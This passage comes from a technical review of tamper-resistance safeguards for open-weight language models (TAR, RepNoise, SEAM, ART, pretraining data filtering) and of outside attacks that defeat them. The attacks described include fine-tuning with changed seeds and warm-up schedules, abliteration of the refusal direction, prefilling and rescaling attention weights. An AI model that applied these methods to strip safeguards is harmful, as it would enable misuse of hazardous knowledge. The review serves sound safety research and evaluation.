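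Tamirisa and colleagues had included RepNoise in their own comparisons and found it weak. After five fine-tuning attacks using a different set of harmful examples, prompts designed to get past refusals succeeded 74.5% of the time against a RepNoise model and 72.5% of the time against an ordinary chat model that had undergone the same attacks. The two models were built on different versions of Llama, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that RepNoise offered protection.

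### TAR: training against simulated attackers

TAR has two stages, and the first, called Random Mapping, is a form of unlearning. It assigns a fixed random vector to every token and trains the model to turn its activations on hazardous text towards those vectors:

L = mean over forget-set texts of [1 − |cos(h(x), r(x))|] + prediction error on the retain set

Here h(x) is the model's activations on text x, and r(x) is the random vectors assigned to the tokens in x. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, so the first term reaches zero when the activations line up with the random vectors. The second term protects the model's other abilities.

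Random Mapping alone does no better than RMU against fine-tuning. It lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on WMDP's biology questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, but 26 fine-tuning attacks raised the score back to 61.6% on average.

The second stage borrows the idea of adversarial training from image recognition. TAR simulates attacks on the model's own weights and trains the model to come out of them without the hazardous knowledge. Its objective is:

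minimise over θ: λ_TR × E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ; D_retain)

θ stands for the model's weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. E is the average over a set of such attackers. D_TR is hazardous text that the simulated attacker didn't train on, and L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked model can't predict that text. L_retain combines the prediction error on harmless text, D_retain, with the distance between the model's current activations on that text and its activations before the second stage. The constants λ_TR and λ_retain balance the two aims. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ_TR to 4 and λ_retain to 1.

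L_TR is negative entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. With only four tokens at 25% each, the entropy would be log 4, or about 1.39. If one token had 97% and the others 1% each, it would be about 0.17. Llama 3 chooses among 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is log 128,256, or about 11.8. Minimising negative entropy pushes the attacked model towards that maximum, where every token is equally likely.

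An earlier method for smaller models tried to maximize the attacker's own prediction error. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this made the error explode during the attacker's first few steps but left it low afterwards. When they used entropy instead, the error stayed high throughout the simulated run.

The main computational problem is working out how to change θ when attack(θ) is the result of many training steps. An exact answer would require tracing the effect of billions of starting weights through the whole attack. TAR instead calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. Suppose a simulated attack moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53. If the gradient at 0.53 shows that a slightly lower value would increase entropy, TAR lowers the original weight from 0.50. This works if the attack would shift the new starting weight by about the same amount, an assumption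 that looks safest for attacks that resemble the simulated ones.

The simulated attacks were a narrow sample. For biology there were six, each lasting 64 steps, and none used LoRA.

Qi and colleagues tested the claim that TAR could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The claim was based on "extensive red teaming evaluations against 28 test-time adversaries", where an adversary is one choice of fine-tuning data and settings.

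### Running the same attack five times

Qi and colleagues first reran the attacks that the designers had run, using the designers' code and checkpoints and changing only the randomness. Fine-tuning usually shuffles the training examples into an order set by a number called the seed. The RepNoise code didn't shuffle them, so every run gave the same result.

The re-test ran each attack on RepNoise five times with different seeds. The published scores fell within the range of these results, so they reflected a real outcome. But at the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five attack runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

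TAR also proved less resistant than originally reported. Qi and colleagues ran three attacks from the original evaluation five times each, for 1,000 steps per run. In that evaluation, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the biology score to about 45%. In the re-test, the score rose from about 25%, the level of guessing, to more than 60% in the best run of every attack, not far below the original model's score.

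An attacker needs only one successful run and can identify it by testing the results. If an attack worked 30% of the time, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). Qi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the defence's worst result over several seeds. Athalye and colleagues gave similar advice about combining different attacks on image classifiers.

TAR's designers later found that their own tests had shown less variation because the software library they used had been replacing their chosen seeds with a default one. As a result, the test attacks always used a data order that had already occurred in the simulated attacks during training.

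### A standard trainer and a different schedule

The TAR and RepNoise teams had each written their own trainer, the program that carries out fine-tuning. RepNoise's trainer measured the prediction error on every token in each example, including the question and the padding, which is filler that makes all the examples in a batch the same length. As a result, each attack partly trained the model to predict filler. Qi and colleagues used a widely tested trainer from Hugging Face and measured the error only on the answers. With these changes, the attacks consistently made the RepNoise model as harmful as the undefended one.

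They also found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test questions appeared in the data that Rosati and colleagues had used for the defence training and the attacks, so a good score could come from resistance to those particular questions. With new, non-overlapping data, they saw no significant difference between the defended and undefended models after fine-tuning.

Attacks on TAR became more stable and more successful with the standard trainer, and also with a different training schedule. One attack in TAR's original evaluation used a short warm-up, a common first stage of fine-tuning in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Its results varied widely from run to run. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up and let the learning rate fall gradually afterwards. The attack then recovered most of the lost accuracy every time, with no noticeable increase in computation.

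The TAR paper had already reported a similar sensitivity. An attack that changed all the weights recovered only part of the biology score, while one with the same settings that used LoRA largely broke the safeguard. The paper didn't emphasise this result when it described what TAR could do. The result also had little effect on the headline figure, an average over all 28 attackers, because only two of them used LoRA. Another 18 were variations of ordinary fine-tuning on the same biology data.

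Such an average can hide successful attacks. In a hypothetical case where 26 attacks left the score at 26% and two raised it to 70%, the average would be about 29%. That looks like a successful defence, but someone trying to recover the knowledge would use one of the two attacks that worked.

### A change of prompt format

Qi and colleagues recovered some of the knowledge in TAR's first biology checkpoint without any fine-tuning. The checkpoint scored 24.0% on the standard WMDP test, which presents each question as plain text. When they added the marker that normally begins a text for Llama 3, it scored 39.8%.

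They also tried the chat formatting that most people's messages to the model would have. The checkpoint then tended to write an explanation that didn't necessarily start with a letter, so the usual scoring, by the probabilities of the four answer letters, understated its knowledge. Even the undefended model's score fell from 71.1% to 56.5% by that method. When GPT-4o or human readers extracted the answers from the full responses, the TAR checkpoint scored over 45%.

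Łucki and colleagues had seen a similar gap in a model that they trained to refuse. The finding was arguably worse for TAR, because it showed that the first stage had unlearned much less than the benchmark suggested. TAR's threat model excluded attacks through prompts, but putting a question to the model in the usual way is hardly an attack.

### A burst of gradients

To find out why a longer warm-up defeated TAR, Qi and colleagues recorded the prediction error and gradient size at each step of the attacks. In the attacks that TAR had resisted, the gradients were extremely large during the first few steps and the error rose sharply. They suspect that these gradients changed the weights too much, damaging the model before it could recover anything. A longer warm-up avoids most of this damage because the early steps are too small to do much harm. With it, the error fell smoothly towards zero.

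If this explanation is right, TAR interfered with the attacker's training procedure and left the knowledge largely intact. It would then resemble the gradient-spoiling image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018.

The explanation partly conflicts with the designers' account. Tamirisa and colleagues adopted the entropy loss because the alternative made the attacker's error rise sharply only in the first few steps. In one of their tests, the attacker's error stayed high for all 1,000 steps, and the model's entropy stayed near its maximum for about the first 200. But a model that was badly damaged at the start could produce the same pattern. Their list of limitations supports that reading. They report that whenever TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, the model's score on harmless subjects was also low.

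Tamirisa and colleagues regard this as acceptable, since an attacker who ends up with a useless model has still failed. That is reasonable if the attacker can't avoid the damage. The damage also means that a low WMDP score after an attack can't show that the knowledge is missing, because a broken model would score just as low.

Qi and colleagues found more direct evidence that the knowledge had survived. They fine-tuned the TAR checkpoint only on its retain set, general biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone, and the score on WMDP's biology questions largely recovered. With some settings and seeds, the same fine-tuning also restored the chemistry and cybersecurity scores. Biology text doesn't teach cybersecurity, so the model must have kept that knowledge.

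RepNoise failed a similar test. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on two separate sets of 100 examples, neither containing harmful questions, and each time it largely regained its ability to answer harmful ones. One set taught the model to adopt an obedient persona, and the other consisted of ordinary instructions. Rosati and colleagues, who designed RepNoise, had tried attacks of the same two kinds and reported that RepNoise could mitigate them. Qi's attacks needed between a third and a half as much computing as the designers' own attack with 10,000 harmful examples. It is hard to tell from the published results why the findings differ, but the disagreement fits the general pattern of outcomes that depend on the details of the run.

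### What TAR did to the rest of the model

Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a safeguard that ruins the model is easy to build, since overwriting the weights with random numbers would be enough. They used MMLU to check TAR's effect on general ability. In the current version of their paper, TAR lowers scores on MMLU subjects outside the restricted field by an average of 10.6 points, which they describe as a trade-off between ability and robustness.

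Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on the two biology checkpoints that TAR's designers released. The table gives their results and those for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Test | No defence | TAR, first checkpoint | TAR, second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic knowledge (%) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks (%) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
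| HumanEval, writing computer programs (%) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered (%) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered (%) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
| GPT-2 perplexity on basic biology answers | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

Accuracy fell far more on GSM8K than on MMLU, where it dropped ten points. The difference probably comes from how the two tests work. An MMLU evaluation needs only the probabilities of four letters, but a model has to write out its working to solve a GSM8K problem, and the TAR checkpoints often wrote gibberish. The table's results are also fairly favorable to TAR, because for most of these tests Qi and colleagues tried the prompt with and without the opening marker and kept the better result. With the marker, the second checkpoint scored 0.1% on GSM8K.

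The last row concerns 100 harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?". Qi and colleagues measured the fluency of the answers by their perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is higher when GPT-2 predicts the tokens less well on average. A perplexity of 3.8 is equivalent to choosing among about four equally likely tokens, and 16.4 to choosing among about sixteen. The second checkpoint answered some of these questions with strings of unrelated fragments in several languages.

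Using TAR to restrict one kind of dangerous knowledge also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests in general. On SORRY-Bench, the first checkpoint answered 58.3% of them, compared with 22.2% for the undefended model. Qi and colleagues think the training may have erased some of the model's earlier refusal training, as other kinds of fine-tuning do.

### The designers' reply

TAR's designers released the second checkpoint in October 2024, after Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first. They had found that the instruction data in their retain set contained a large amount of biology from the forget set, so one part of the training worked to preserve some of the knowledge that another part worked to remove. They cleaned the data and retrained the model with the same method and settings.

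At their request, Qi and colleagues used the second checkpoint for their main results, including the repeated runs with different seeds. Cleaning the data fixed the weakness to format changes, and the new checkpoint scored between 24% and 28% on WMDP's biology questions with every combination of chat formatting and opening marker. But its perplexity on basic biology was much worse than the first checkpoint's. Some of the accidental biology in the old retain set had probably also protected harmless knowledge.

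The current version of the TAR paper also claims less than the one Qi and colleagues quoted. The earlier version claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but the current one claims only "hundreds of steps", and its attacks last 500 steps by default. It uses 26 test attackers for biology, down from 28, and 24 for each of the other two fields. Tamirisa and colleagues credit Qi's group with showing that results at 1,000 steps vary with the order of the data, and confirm this in their own experiments. They maintain that TAR holds up consistently for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, and point out that they trained it against attacks of only 64 steps.

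In the current results, TAR has a large advantage over other methods in these tests. The 26 attacks raise the biology score to 35.2% on average with TAR, compared with 64.9% with RMU. TAR's averages for chemistry and cybersecurity are 27.1% and 28.6%. Each attack is now averaged over three seeds, which is better than using one, though an average can still hide a successful run. The results are also reported separately for each attacker, and TAR's robustness to LoRA varies.

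Qi's published runs lasted 1,000 steps, so they don't refute the narrower claim, which covers only 500. But some of the 26 attackers in the current evaluation use the original short warm-up, and none use the longer one that worked most reliably for Qi. An attacker also has no reason to stop at 500 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues believe that further work could fix such weaknesses. For example, one attack that fine-tunes on the retain set and the forget set in succession had broken earlier versions of TAR, so they added a short version of it to the simulated attacks. The score after the full attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attackers fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The improvement is substantial, and it extended to attacks they hadn't patched. However, the 58.7% also measures what an unanticipated attack could achieve, and future attackers will look for other such attacks.

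### Whether raising the cost is enough

Qi and colleagues concede that TAR and RepNoise may still make some attacks harder, and they credit both teams with early progress on a difficult problem. Someone who fine-tuned a TAR model once with common settings might well end up with a broken model and give up. TAR may also protect somewhat against restoring hazardous knowledge by accident. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts, its score on economics questions rose by five points, while its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This was a mild test, because they used much smaller training steps than in most of their attacks. The recovery from the retain set is more relevant to a hospital that wants to train the model on biology.

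TAR adds little work for a determined attacker. Qi and colleagues got past it by repeating a run a few times or changing the schedule, which takes some skill but little additional computing. Once one attacker succeeds, they can upload the altered model, and nobody else has to repeat the attack. TAR also leaves the developer with a model that can barely do school mathematics.

Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around tamper-resistant safeguards, and recommend using them to supplement other measures. They also argue that American tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a developer whose model is easy to convert to harmful uses may fall short of that standard. A safeguard that only slows attackers down might count as such a precaution, but a court or regulator would need to know by how much, and against which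 attacks. TAR's reported resistance fell from 5,000 steps to 500 between revisions of the same paper.

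## Later tamper-resistance methods under shared tests

The shrinking claim for TAR fits a wider pattern. Casper and colleagues found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In outside tests, the best result they know of is resistance to several hundred training steps. One step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than it first looks, though still large. At eight examples per step, 10,000 examples make 1,250 steps. Casper's coauthors include Dan Hendrycks, who helped design TAR, and Peter Henderson, who helped break it, so the comparison is hard to dismiss as partisan. The paper also doubts that resistance to thousands of steps would be much of a barrier, because such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

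Claims were also hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks, data and scores, and outsiders usually re-tested only one or two methods at a time. In 2026 two groups published shared test suites that run the same attacks on many models.

### TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to about 8 billion weights each. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a built-in defence, including TAR. For these, they used the weights released by each defence's designers, so a failure can't be due to a poor reimplementation of the method.

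Every model was tested against nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, to imitate a user who damages the safeguards by accident. Six fine-tune it on harmful data in different forms, and the last disturbs the model's activations while it runs. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging one. The search addresses a problem seen in Qi's re-tests, where a small change of settings could turn a failed attack into a successful one.

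StrongREJECT scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer is. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on each. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. After harmless fine-tuning alone, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35. In a smaller trial with one attack, a 70-billion-weight Llama reached 0.93, so the larger model was no more resistant.

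An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without such a limit, the search can pick a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost too much knowledge to be of much use to anyone planning harm. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the search raised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of why these defences wear away, also requires a successful attack to leave the model both harmful and capable.

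The limit is relative to each model's own score before the attack. The TAR model started at about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended version, so an attacker only had to keep its score above roughly 16%. TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, the clearest gain among the five defences, but most of the model's loss of ability happened before the attack. The suite also scores only whether a model refuses, so it doesn't test TAR's main purpose, withholding knowledge of weapons.

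Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to three models each, using the settings in the original papers. With four of them, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the models still became harmful. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

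Some of these methods had been designed for weaker attackers, so the team also tried an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. After they tuned the defences against this attack, one called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of Booster or TAR got the score below 0.82. These defences may therefore be useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers and worries about small amounts of harmful data, but they offer almost no protection against someone who has the weights and intends to misuse them.

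The suite isn't entirely independent of the methods it tests, because Stephen Casper, one of its authors, also helped design LAT, one of the five defences. If anything, this makes the poor results more believable.

### TamperTest: scoring the whole attack

Hossain and colleagues judged each model by its state after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) argue in *TamperTest* that the model's behavior during the attack also matters. A model that stays safe for 400 steps before failing is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally harmful.

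They fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps with each of four kinds of data and tested them every 100 steps. Safety at step t is 1 minus the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Their tamper resistance integral adds up the product over the attack:

TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

The published scores lie between 0 and 1, which is consistent with averaging over the steps. Multiplying safety by capability at each step and then averaging can give a different result from averaging each one first. Suppose a model were perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, then perfectly capable but unsafe for the second. Averaging first would give 0.5 for each, and a product of 0.25. Multiplying first gives 0, which is right because the model was never safe and capable at the same time.

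TAR ranked last, whether its score is the 0.145 in the paper's table or the 0.161 in the text. Its safety averaged 0.917 and its capability only 0.144. The safety figure corresponds to an accuracy of about 8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the TAR model was probably failing to give readable answers, which the measure counts as safety. The low capability score corrects for this, which is a good reason to include capability.

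The ranking among the other models is less informative. Phi-3-Mini, an undefended model, came first with 0.358. A model could score about that without resisting relearning at all, if it started at 45% on the hazardous questions and 65% on the general ones and stayed there, since 0.55 × 0.65 is 0.36. A model can therefore get a high integral by never having learned much dangerous biology, as well as by resisting relearning it. LAT scored 0.321, slightly above an undefended Llama's 0.316, but changing the number of examples per step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, and the two were built on different versions of Llama. Each test also used only 100 questions.

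### SEAM: a model that damages itself

If an attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, a defender could try to build one that loses its capabilities when trained to be harmful. Henderson and colleagues proposed such "self-destructing" models in 2023, and *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) extended the idea to large language models with a method called SEAM. The model works normally, and a company can fine-tune it for harmless tasks, but fine-tuning it on harmful data is meant to destroy its capabilities.

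SEAM relies on the gradient, which here points towards weights with a higher error, so fine-tuning moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_a be the gradient on harmful data and g_b the gradient on harmless data. SEAM trains the model until the two point in opposite directions, by minimising this loss:

L = L_ul + α × L_up + β × cos(g_a, g_b)

In an example model with two weights, the gradient of the error on harmful data, g_a, is (2, 1), and the gradient of the error on harmless data, g_b, is (−2, −1). An attacker who takes a step of size 0.01 to reduce the harmful-data error changes the weights by (−0.02, −0.01). This lowers the error on harmful data by about 0.05 and raises the error on harmless data by the same amount, so each step towards the attacker's goal reduces general ability. The L_ul term raises the error on harmful answers before release, so the attacker has to take more steps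 and does more damage. The L_up term, which is the error on refusals to harmful questions, keeps the model stable. When Wang and colleagues left out the cosine term, attacks no longer affected general ability, so that term causes the collapse.

Training on the cosine requires calculating how the gradients change as the weights change. For a model with 7 billion weights, an exact calculation would require a table with 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the change by moving the weights a tiny distance, computing the gradients again and taking the difference.

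In tests of the SEAM defence, Llama-2-7B was attacked with and without protection, using 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates and 20 seeds per rate. The undefended model's harmfulness rose to between 47% and 80%, while its average on four general tests stayed near 50%. The SEAM model's harmfulness averaged at most 5.5%. It kept most of its general ability under the gentlest attack, but its general score fell to about 26% under the two strongest, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. Before any attack, SEAM had lowered general ability by less than a point, far less than TAR did.

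Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%. They report that no attack in their main series produced this result, but some of their other results met both conditions. A protected Llama-3.2-3B reached 17.5% harmfulness with a general score of 40.4%. Llama-2-7B reached 11.7% with almost all its ability intact when the harmful questions came from categories left out of the defence training. These breaches are small, since the undefended models became much more harmful under most of the same attacks.

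The obvious adaptive attack is to train on harmless data as well, which pulls the weights back towards usefulness. When Wang and colleagues increased the weight on the harmless data, harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4% and general ability recovered slightly. They stopped there, just under their own threshold, and left attacks that preserve ability to future work. Hossain's suite didn't include SEAM, but it did include SDD, another self-destructive method. SDD trains a model to answer harmful questions with fluent, irrelevant text, so that later training towards harmful answers should spoil its ability to follow instructions. It was among the four defences that made almost no difference.

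### Attacks that need no training

SEAM's defense takes effect only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two well-known attacks that don't train the model at all. The first, abliteration, uses the finding that a chat model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activations. The attacker estimates that direction and edits the weights to remove it, much as Łucki and colleagues removed the directions that RMU had added. The second, prefilling, supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

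Their summary reports that success rates against protected models rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The table shows the share of harmful requests in each of three sets that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered before and after abliteration.

| Harmful requests answered (%) | No defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, no attack | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| BeaverTails, abliteration | 85 | 73 | 26 |
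| AdvBench, no attack | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| AdvBench, abliteration | 97 | 96 | 62 or 68 |
| HarmBench, no attack | 7 | 1 | 29 |
| HarmBench, abliteration | 97 | 93 | 33 or 77 |

SEAM offered almost no protection on two of the three sets. Prefilling was a much weaker attack. It usually added less than ten points for models of this size, though it raised a small Qwen model protected by SEAM from 1% to 34%.

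The figures for TAR need more caution because the paper's main table puts abliteration's success on HarmBench at 33%, while a later table that is supposed to cover the same full search puts it at 77%. The current version still contains both. TAR already answered 29% of these requests with no attack, so the attack achieved almost nothing if 33% is correct, and TAR failed badly if 77% is. The 29% is also an exception to the summary's "below 10%". The rise from 5% to 26% on BeaverTails is firmer evidence that TAR is vulnerable, but also that it resists better than SEAM.

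Kuo and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if any of up to 96 variants worked on a given request. That suits an attacker who can check the answers, but it overstates how often a single edited model would answer. With one variant chosen at random, the SEAM model answered only 4% of BeaverTails requests. With one variant chosen by testing on separate requests, it answered 58%, so a little testing beforehand recovers most of the success lost by using only one variant.

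Kuo's team trained its own versions of TAR and SEAM. Its TAR taught the model to refuse, using preference training instead of the entropy loss, so the results don't bear directly on the biology checkpoints that TAR's designers released. Any weakness in SEAM could also partly reflect how the team trained it.

In a separate comparison, Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned several protected models on a mixture with 10% harmful data. The SEAM model then gave harmful answers 73.4% of the time, against 76.6% for the undefended model. Wang and colleagues had reported harmfulness below 10% with 20% harmful data. Kuo's attack showed the model about twenty times as many examples, counting repeats, which may explain the gap, and so may differences in how the defence was trained. Kuo's comparison doesn't include general ability after fine-tuning, so some of the SEAM models may have lost that ability, as SEAM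 is designed to make them do. Re-testing SEAM's released weights for both harmfulness and general ability would settle this.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, extended the question to other kinds of safeguard. The study combined malicious standing instructions with prefilling, and separately removed the refusal direction. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a Llama with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers aimed for safe behaviour from the first stage of training. Harmful answers increased substantially on the study's safety tests. The SafeLM result suggests that starting safety training early doesn't by itself make refusal hard to remove.

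### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues also propose a fix, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which borrows TAR's approach. Each training step abliterates a copy of the model, choosing the layer where this does most to elicit harmful answers. As in TAR, the step then updates the original weights using the gradient from the attacked copy, here to make those answers less probable. A second loss term trains the model to refuse.

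On a small Gemma model, ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%. Adding it to SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR lowered it from 76% to 55%. The Gemma model with ART alone also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, while TAR and ART together lowered the success rate of fine-tuning to 43% and of abliteration to 67%. These are improvements, but if a model still answers two-thirds of harmful requests after abliteration, which takes little compute, its safeguards do not make it safe to release.

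The published results for ART include no test against an attack designed specifically to defeat it. An adaptive attacker could estimate the refusal direction again after each removal and repeat the edit. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes another defence against abliteration, tests such an attack over eight rounds. Several kinds of defence weakened in the later rounds. Against a Llama-3 model with the new defence, the attack's success rate peaked at 65% in the fifth round, by which time the model's conversation quality score had fallen from 7.67 to 6.17. The full attack took 15 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor. It is unknown whether ART would hold up better or worse.

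### Whether abliteration refutes a claim about fine-tuning

On a strict reading, abliteration does not refute SEAM's claim. Wang and colleagues define SEAM's attacker as someone who fine-tunes the model on harmful data, and TAR's designers likewise considered only fine-tuning. SEAM makes harmful gradients destructive, but abliteration doesn't use those gradients. The fine-tuning result from Kuo's team is stronger evidence against SEAM, despite its uncertainties, because it falls within the stated threat model.

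Kuo and colleagues reply that anyone who has the weights can use these attacks, and would probably try them before paying for fine-tuning. Their case is good because the designers describe their methods more broadly than their tests support. Wang and colleagues claim "intrinsic resilience to misalignment attempts", and removing a model's refusals is such an attempt. "Tamper-resistant" likewise suggests protection against weight edits in general, which include abliteration. The narrow claims can still be true, but the names and summaries overstate the protection.

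The narrow claim alone is of little use to a developer deciding whether to publish a model. An attacker will take the easiest route, so blocking harder ones adds no protection while that route stays open. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* therefore recommends testing models against changes to prompts, activations and weights before release.

Removing a model's refusals is enough for an attacker if the model already has the harmful knowledge, as it does in most of these tests, but doesn't help if the model never learned it. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open-weight models will need defences that eliminate harmful knowledge. RMU's record suggests that this is difficult after training, which leaves the option of not teaching the model that knowledge.

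## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights: data filtering and distillation

Every defence discussed so far starts with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Pretraining data filtering instead removes that material from the training text before the model is trained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on hazardous biology. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and published the weights for others to test.

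### How the filter worked

The filter has two automatic stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from WMDP's papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of the training documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further checks. The rest can go to a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, which rejects any that look too much like the hazardous papers. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

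On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the term list alone caught 98% of the documents on hazardous topics, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about those topics. The "strong" filter removes everything the list flags, which is 8.4% of the main training text. The "weak" filter does the same for the main text. But in a shorter final phase of training, which has more academic and instructional material, it uses the classifier to keep harmless documents that the list flagged.

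Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, so these models are weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at that point because the unfiltered model had passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions.

They also found that a WMDP score partly measures skill at guessing. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models, shown the four options without the question, all chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, so O'Brien and colleagues scored the remaining 868 separately. In another version of the test, the model sees only the question, and its answer is whichever of the four options it assigns the highest probability as a reply.

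| Accuracy (%) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, guessable questions removed | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| WMDP biology, no options shown | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Filtering barely changed general ability, whereas TAR had ruined it. But the filtered models fall to chance level only when the questions come without answer options, and the unfiltered model had little biology knowledge to begin with. On the harder-to-guess questions, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models is about nine points, compared with the 35-point drop that RMU caused in Zephyr-7B, so there was less for an attacker to recover.

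### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning each one on the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. They went through the set twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. Two runs changed all the weights and two used LoRA. With RMU, quick recovery showed that the model still had the knowledge. Here the attacker has to teach the model material it hasn't seen, so recovery should be slow.

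O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as the best defences applied after training. Those defences were circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful text point in an unrelated direction, and circuit breaking combined with LAT. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

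These results are averages over the four runs, not the attacker's best, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that other attacks would do better than theirs. An attack that optimised changes to the activations already did surprisingly well, raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their scores on questions without answer options. The researchers suspect it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

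### What filtering doesn't prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract this way, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right paper can read it without a model, though this is less reassuring if the reader is a novice who needs the paper explained.

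Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on attitudes. Filtering toxic text out of the training data didn't consistently make models harder to turn harmful, perhaps because a model doesn't need special knowledge to be abusive. Casper and colleagues cite further mixed results, including one kind of filtering that didn't work on gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered, so it's hard to tell why only some attempts work.

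O'Brien and colleagues tried to go beyond filtering by also training models on deliberately false biology. This often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores, possibly because any text about biology helps a model guess.

### An outside attack on the released models

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) appear to have published the only outside attack on these checkpoints, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They describe the filtered models' resistance as an artifact of how the weights are scaled. Domenic Rosati, the lead author, also led the work on RepNoise.

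The argument depends on a property of attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each token draws on the others by multiplying "queries" by "keys". Suppose a query is 2 and a key is 3, so their product is 6. Multiplying the query by 8 and dividing the key by 8 gives 16 and 0.375, and the product is still 6. The model behaves exactly as before, but training affects it differently, because a training step changes each number in proportion to the other. A step that would have moved the original product by 0.13 moves the rescaled one by about 2.56. With one pass over those weights, the attacker has in effect changed their learning rate.

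Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and strong-filter models on WMDP biology for 293 steps with three seeds, then measured accuracy on the training questions and held-out ones.

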